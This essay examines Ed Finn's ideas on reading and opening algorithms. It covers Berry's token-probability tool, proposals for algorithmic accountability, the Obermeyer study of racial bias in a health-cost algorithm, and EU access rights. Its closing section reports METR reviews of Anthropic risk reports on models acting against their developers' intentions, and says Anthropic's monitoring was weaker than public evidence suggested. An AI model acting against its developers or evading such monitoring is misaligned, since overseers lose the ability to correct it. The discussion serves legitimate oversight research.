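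Of those told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 79% of those given the neutral description and 44% of those given the malicious one. People told that it was caring rated its advice more highly. Their conversations also grew more positive, while the conversations of people who thought it was malicious grew more negative. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA.

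This is good evidence for a claim in Finn's coda, that the metaphors people use for computational systems affect how well they can work with them. The evidence covers people's opinions and the tone of their conversations, but doesn't show whether the support helped them. Finn still draws practical advice from it in ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, warning that people who approach AI suspiciously will create antagonistic relationships with it. Whether this advice holds depends on what the AI is doing, since suspicion helped people against Orchinik and Rand's persuasive chatbots.

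Finn's view of generative AI is less hopeful than his remarks about collaboration in 2017. In *AI's evolving role in art, storytelling and marketing*, Bhargava asked him whether AI can truly imagine. Finn said that a language model writing a haiku about a duck is not imagining the duck. It simulates language, whereas human imagination also draws on a body and its senses. He complained that AI art offers a "medium average" of the material that went into it, and that companies profit from millions of people's work without paying them. He expects artists to break the tools and push their boundaries, and describes AI as "people all the way down". He also discussed AI and creative work with the writer Ken Liu on the podcast of the Center for Science and the Imagination (2025).

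### Humanities experiments on language models

Other scholars want to be involved earlier, while engineers are still designing the systems. *Doing AI Differently*, a white paper that the Alan Turing Institute in London published in July 2025, argues that the humanities should be integral to technical work on AI. It warns that a few dominant architectures spread the same design limitations across many applications. Its proposals include "interpretive technologies", systems that would represent several valid perspectives on a question instead of producing a single answer.

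The paper sets out a research vision but reports no test of such a system. The initiative has involved more than 150 researchers on six continents, according to *Shaping AI design through the humanities*, a page from UKRI, Britain's national research funder. The New Real's *Doing AI Differently* announces £1 million for four projects. UKRI required them to start by October 2026 and finish by March 2028, so their results are still to come.

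David Berry, a digital humanities scholar at the University of Sussex, has already produced some work of this kind. In *AI Sprints*, Berry (2025) proposed that researchers use language models to suggest framings and themes for their material, but warned of "cognitive delegation", handing interpretive judgement to a system that lacks human understanding. In *LLMbench*, Berry (2026) presented a free tool for studying the models' own writing. It shows two responses to a prompt side by side, along with the words each model could have used instead. It finds these alternatives in the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software running the model usually picks each token partly at random, using these probabilities.

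Berry asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both now old models, about Italo Calvino's lecture *Cybernetics and Ghosts* and its relevance to AI. Gemini's 26th token was "concerning", with a probability of 11.76%, although "the" (15.11%), "through" (13.91%) and "in" (12.80%) were all more likely. GPT-4o's was "and" (49.27%), and the second most likely token was a full stop (37.19%). Berry reads the first case as an open choice that could have changed the shape of the argument, and the second as a nearly binary choice between continuing the sentence and ending it.

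Berry measures this openness by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each candidate. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over more candidates. He gives 2.315 bits for Gemini and 1.567 for GPT-4o. The Gemini figure is too low. It matches the entropy of the five listed candidates rescaled to total 100%, but they hold only 65.3% of the probability. Treating the rest as a single candidate gives 2.44 bits, and dividing it among many words would give more. GPT-4o's top five hold over 99%, so its figure hardly changes, and the contrast between the models is larger than Berry reports.

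Some of his other numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The two responses differ at 281 token positions, and the shorter one has only 287, but once two texts diverge, their positions no longer line up. Berry also tested small changes to the prompt. Gemini's answer shared 33% of its words with the original after he added a full stop, and 41% after he added "step by step". But five runs of the unchanged prompt shared only 42.4% on average. If the tool measures overlap the same way in both tests, much of the apparent effect of the full stop may be ordinary variation between runs.

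That variation is the most useful result for Finn's program because it shows how little a critic learns from a single response. It also complicates his remark about averages, since each response is a sample from many possible ones, and in this case the software did not choose the most likely word. The range of likely words may still be conventional, which is perhaps what Finn meant, but a critic would have to compare many responses to show that.

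Berry says that readers cannot tell from entropy whether a model was at a real turning point in an argument or choosing between near-synonyms, so they still have to interpret the text themselves. His method also depends on companies releasing the probabilities. Google and OpenAI did so for the models he compared, but when he wrote, Anthropic did not provide them for Claude through its public interface, so scholars could read only Claude's finished text.

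## Opening systems to inspection: Finn's proposals and other forms of accountability

When a company releases only its system's output, critics have to guess at the rest. In Issues in Science and Technology, Finn calls for "fistulated algorithms", systems with a deliberate opening through which outsiders can watch them work. The term comes from the fistulated cows kept at veterinary schools, living animals with a surgical hole in the flank through which students can examine the stomach at work. Someone had half-jokingly suggested the cow to Finn as a model for software.

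### The cow and the black box

The image suits Finn's view of algorithms because the cow is alive, whereas studying the prize-winning code that Netflix never used would be like dissecting a dead one. But the image leaves out the politics, namely that the cow's owner decides where to cut the hole and who may look through it.

Finn wants "new rules and procedures for prying open these black boxes" in cases where a system could spread falsehoods or keep an injustice going. He names three measures:

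- People should have a right to see what data a company has collected about them and how the company uses it.
- They should have easy access to privacy settings and opt-outs that make clear what bargain they are striking.
- Models with "real human significance" should use definitions and calculations that are open to public review. Finn's example is a model of health care that helps determine insurance benefits.

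He regards the rights over personal data as common sense and the open calculations as more ambitious.

Outsiders often can't see that a black box threatens injustice until it is opened, so it is hard to use that threat as the reason for opening it. Public review avoids this problem if it covers every important model, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. That makes it Finn's best proposal, but he doesn't say who would decide which models are important, who would review them, or what a company would have to do if the reviewers found a fault.

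Finn makes these demands in the policy essay. In the abstract of the book's coda, he writes about understanding and collaboration instead. Even in the essay, he wants systems opened partly for the "thrill of discovery". Discovery may require a different kind of openness from accountability, because a biologist who wants to know why an equation works is asking a different question from a rejected loan applicant who wants to know whether the lender treated her fairly.

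### Regulators, reporters, cryptographers and critics

Other writers are more specific about who should inspect these systems. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale examines companies that score people's reputations, rank search results and run financial markets, and shows how the law helps them keep their methods secret. He proposes "qualified transparency", in which a company discloses its data and methods to regulators or other trusted reviewers, who keep the sensitive parts confidential. This answers the common objection that publishing a method would help competitors and cheats, but it requires the public to trust the reviewers.

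In "Algorithmic Accountability" (2015), Nicholas Diakopoulos, a scholar of computational journalism, explains how reporters can infer a system's rule without the company's permission by varying what they put in and recording what comes out. In 2012, for example, The Wall Street Journal simulated visits to the website of Staples, an office-supplies chain, from different places and found that prices varied, apparently depending on how close the shopper was to a rival's store. Reporters can establish such differences, but they usually have to guess the reason.

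Joshua Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue in "Accountable Algorithms" (2017) that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Someone who reads the published code still can't tell whether the organisation ran that code on her case. They propose that, before making any decisions, the organisation publish a cryptographic commitment, which hides the rule it will use but exposes any later attempt to change it. With each decision, the organisation would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the result follows from that rule without revealing the rule or anyone's private data. Entrants in a visa lottery could use such a proof to check that the draw was honest. But an organisation that applies an unfair rule consistently will also pass, unless someone has first defined fairness precisely enough to check.

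Safiya Noble, a scholar of information studies, is the closest of these writers to Finn's experimental humanist. Her book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) grew out of Google searches for "black girls", which in 2011 put pornography at the top of the first page. Noble read the page as a critic reads a text, asking who profited from it and which older stereotypes of Black women it repeated. She published an article on search in *Bitch* magazine in 2012. That August, by her account, pornography stopped leading the results for "black girls", though it still dominated searches for Latina and Asian girls. Noble writes that she cannot know what pressure caused the change.

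Noble's case is the best test here of whether humanistic work can prompt a correction, and the answer is a qualified yes. Google fixed what she had criticised, but it was also revising its search engine for other reasons. If it had accepted her wider argument about race and advertising, it would have had reason to fix related searches too. A 2015 case also shows that publicity can bring a quick fix without the company addressing the underlying problem. The programmer Jacky Alciné complained on Twitter that Google Photos had labelled a picture of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Google removed the label by the next day, but Wired reported in 2018 that it had done so by blocking the word.

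| Approach | Who inspects | What they see | What can force a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | Users and the public | Personal data, definitions and calculations | New rules, which he leaves open |
| Pasquale | Regulators and trusted reviewers | Data and methods, in confidence | Legal penalties |
| Diakopoulos | Journalists | Inputs and outputs | Publicity |
| Kroll and colleagues | People affected by a decision, courts and overseers | Proof that the organisation kept to its rule | A legal challenge, if the proof fails |
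| Noble | Scholars and ordinary users | Public results and their history | Publicity, and regulation if lawmakers respond |

### The algorithm that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a system much like Finn's health-insurance example. American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because this help is expensive, they use commercial software to choose which patients get it. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

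The researchers obtained one tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the tool's inputs, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later health records. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty, distance, distrust and the way doctors treat Black patients may all contribute to that gap.

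If R is the risk score, C the cost of care and H the number of chronic conditions, the average cost at a given score was roughly equal:

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

The average illness at that score was not:

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

In Finn's terms, cost was an abstraction of need, and it left out the care that people needed and never received.

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the injustice, but no software could achieve it, because the swaps rely on illnesses recorded in the year the software is meant to predict.

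The researchers also trained predictors on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The group chosen by chronic conditions accounted for modestly less of all costs than the group chosen by total cost (12.1% against 16.5%), but for more of the active chronic conditions (14.8% against 10.5%).

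### What a reader could have suspected

Several of the other methods would have missed this bias. The hospital could have supplied a valid cryptographic proof for every score, since the software applied the same rule to every patient. A reporter who submitted the same medical record twice, changing only the patient's race, would have found no difference, because race was not an input. To find the bias, she would have had to vary past spending while holding illness constant, a test she would have tried only if she already suspected the bias. Noble's question about whose history the data record is the right one, but risk scores do not appear on a public page.

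A regulator with Pasquale's powers could have seen that the software was designed to predict cost. But she would have approved it if she had then tested only how well it predicted cost for each race. Finn's personal-data measures would have done little better. A patient who inspected her file could have found every bill correct, and if she had opted out of the scoring, she might have lost the chance of extra help.

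Public review of definitions would have worked much better, because it would have drawn attention to the fact that the algorithm used cost to stand for need. A careful reader could have noticed this by 2016, when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs. Anyone who knew both facts and asked what "cost" left out, as Finn's algorithmic reading would require, could have predicted the direction of the bias.

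She could not have proved it, and simple averages would have misled her. Black patients at this hospital cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. Only a comparison between equally ill patients revealed the shortfall. She also couldn't have known whether doctors were correcting the scores, which they did only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, against 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each group with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

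*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* treats the case as a possible failure of literacy among data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians. This is plausible for clinicians, who may not have known that a low score could reflect years of undertreatment. It explains less about the developers, who understood prediction well and followed their industry's usual practice, but seem to have overlooked undertreatment in American medicine.

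### After the study

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They also began an unpaid collaboration with the company to build a better version.

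Public authorities also acted. In October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary made the software, to stop using it unless the company could show that the software did not discriminate. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule requiring health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the tools they use to support decisions about patients. The rule makes hospitals and insurers responsible for this work, but they may not know what a supplier's software predicts unless the supplier tells them.

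Later research suggests that inspection can require only a small amount of data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for comparing possible prediction targets on health-care data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. The sample was enough to identify the target that produced the least bias. But it had to include race, cost and health for the same patients, and a company could easily leave that combination out of a public release.

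### Seeing inside and holding to account

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in "Seeing without knowing" (2018) that being able to see inside a system is a poor substitute for having power over the people who run it. They list ten limits of transparency. For example, a company can disclose a fault without fixing it, or bury important facts under trivial ones. Disclosure may also leave the checking to individuals, and the system may change after they have looked. They recommend looking across a system, at its connections with people and institutions, as well as inside it.

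Their criticism applies to Finn's cow and to his measures on personal data, both of which rely on individuals to look. It applies much less to his theory, because a culture machine already includes the people and institutions around the code. The health-care case supports both sides. The bias came from unequal treatment across the system, which inspecting the software alone would not reveal, but changing one thing inside the software produced the 84% reduction. The company also chose to cooperate, which Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge other developers might not do.

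### What outsiders can inspect now

European Union law now gives outsiders some access that does not depend on companies' goodwill. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Independent researchers can ask a national regulator to approve a project on systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights or elections. If the regulator approves it, the company must provide the necessary data, including unpublished data. The detailed rules have applied since 29 October 2025. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

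A European researcher doing work like Noble's could therefore request internal data about Google's search results. Article 40 would not help with a study of Netflix like Finn's, because the Act defines a platform as a service that distributes material from its users, and Netflix distributes its own catalogue. Article 40 does not cover hospital software either.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, separately gives individuals a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the credit company had actually used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. If the credit company claims a trade secret,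 it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. Article 86 of the AI Act also provides for a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision. The Act's list of such systems includes credit scoring and the pricing of health insurance, which is very close to Finn's example.

A patient could learn from this kind of explanation that her score was low because the software predicted that her care would cost little. That would be useful, but she would still need other patients' records to find out whether equally ill people had received higher scores.

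Outside review of the most advanced AI models still depends largely on agreements with the companies that build them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates such models, has reviewed several risk reports from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

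Even a highly algorithmically literate reader could not have reached that conclusion from the public report, because the report did not include the examples. This strongly supports Finn's demand to open systems to inspection.

Anthropic later gave METR much wider access, but the public could see little of what METR saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster, though the reviewers could still publish their main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The arrangement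 resembles Pasquale's qualified transparency, except that the trusted reviewer has no legal powers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings is some evidence of its independence, but it doesn't answer the objection about revocable authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor for finding a problem.
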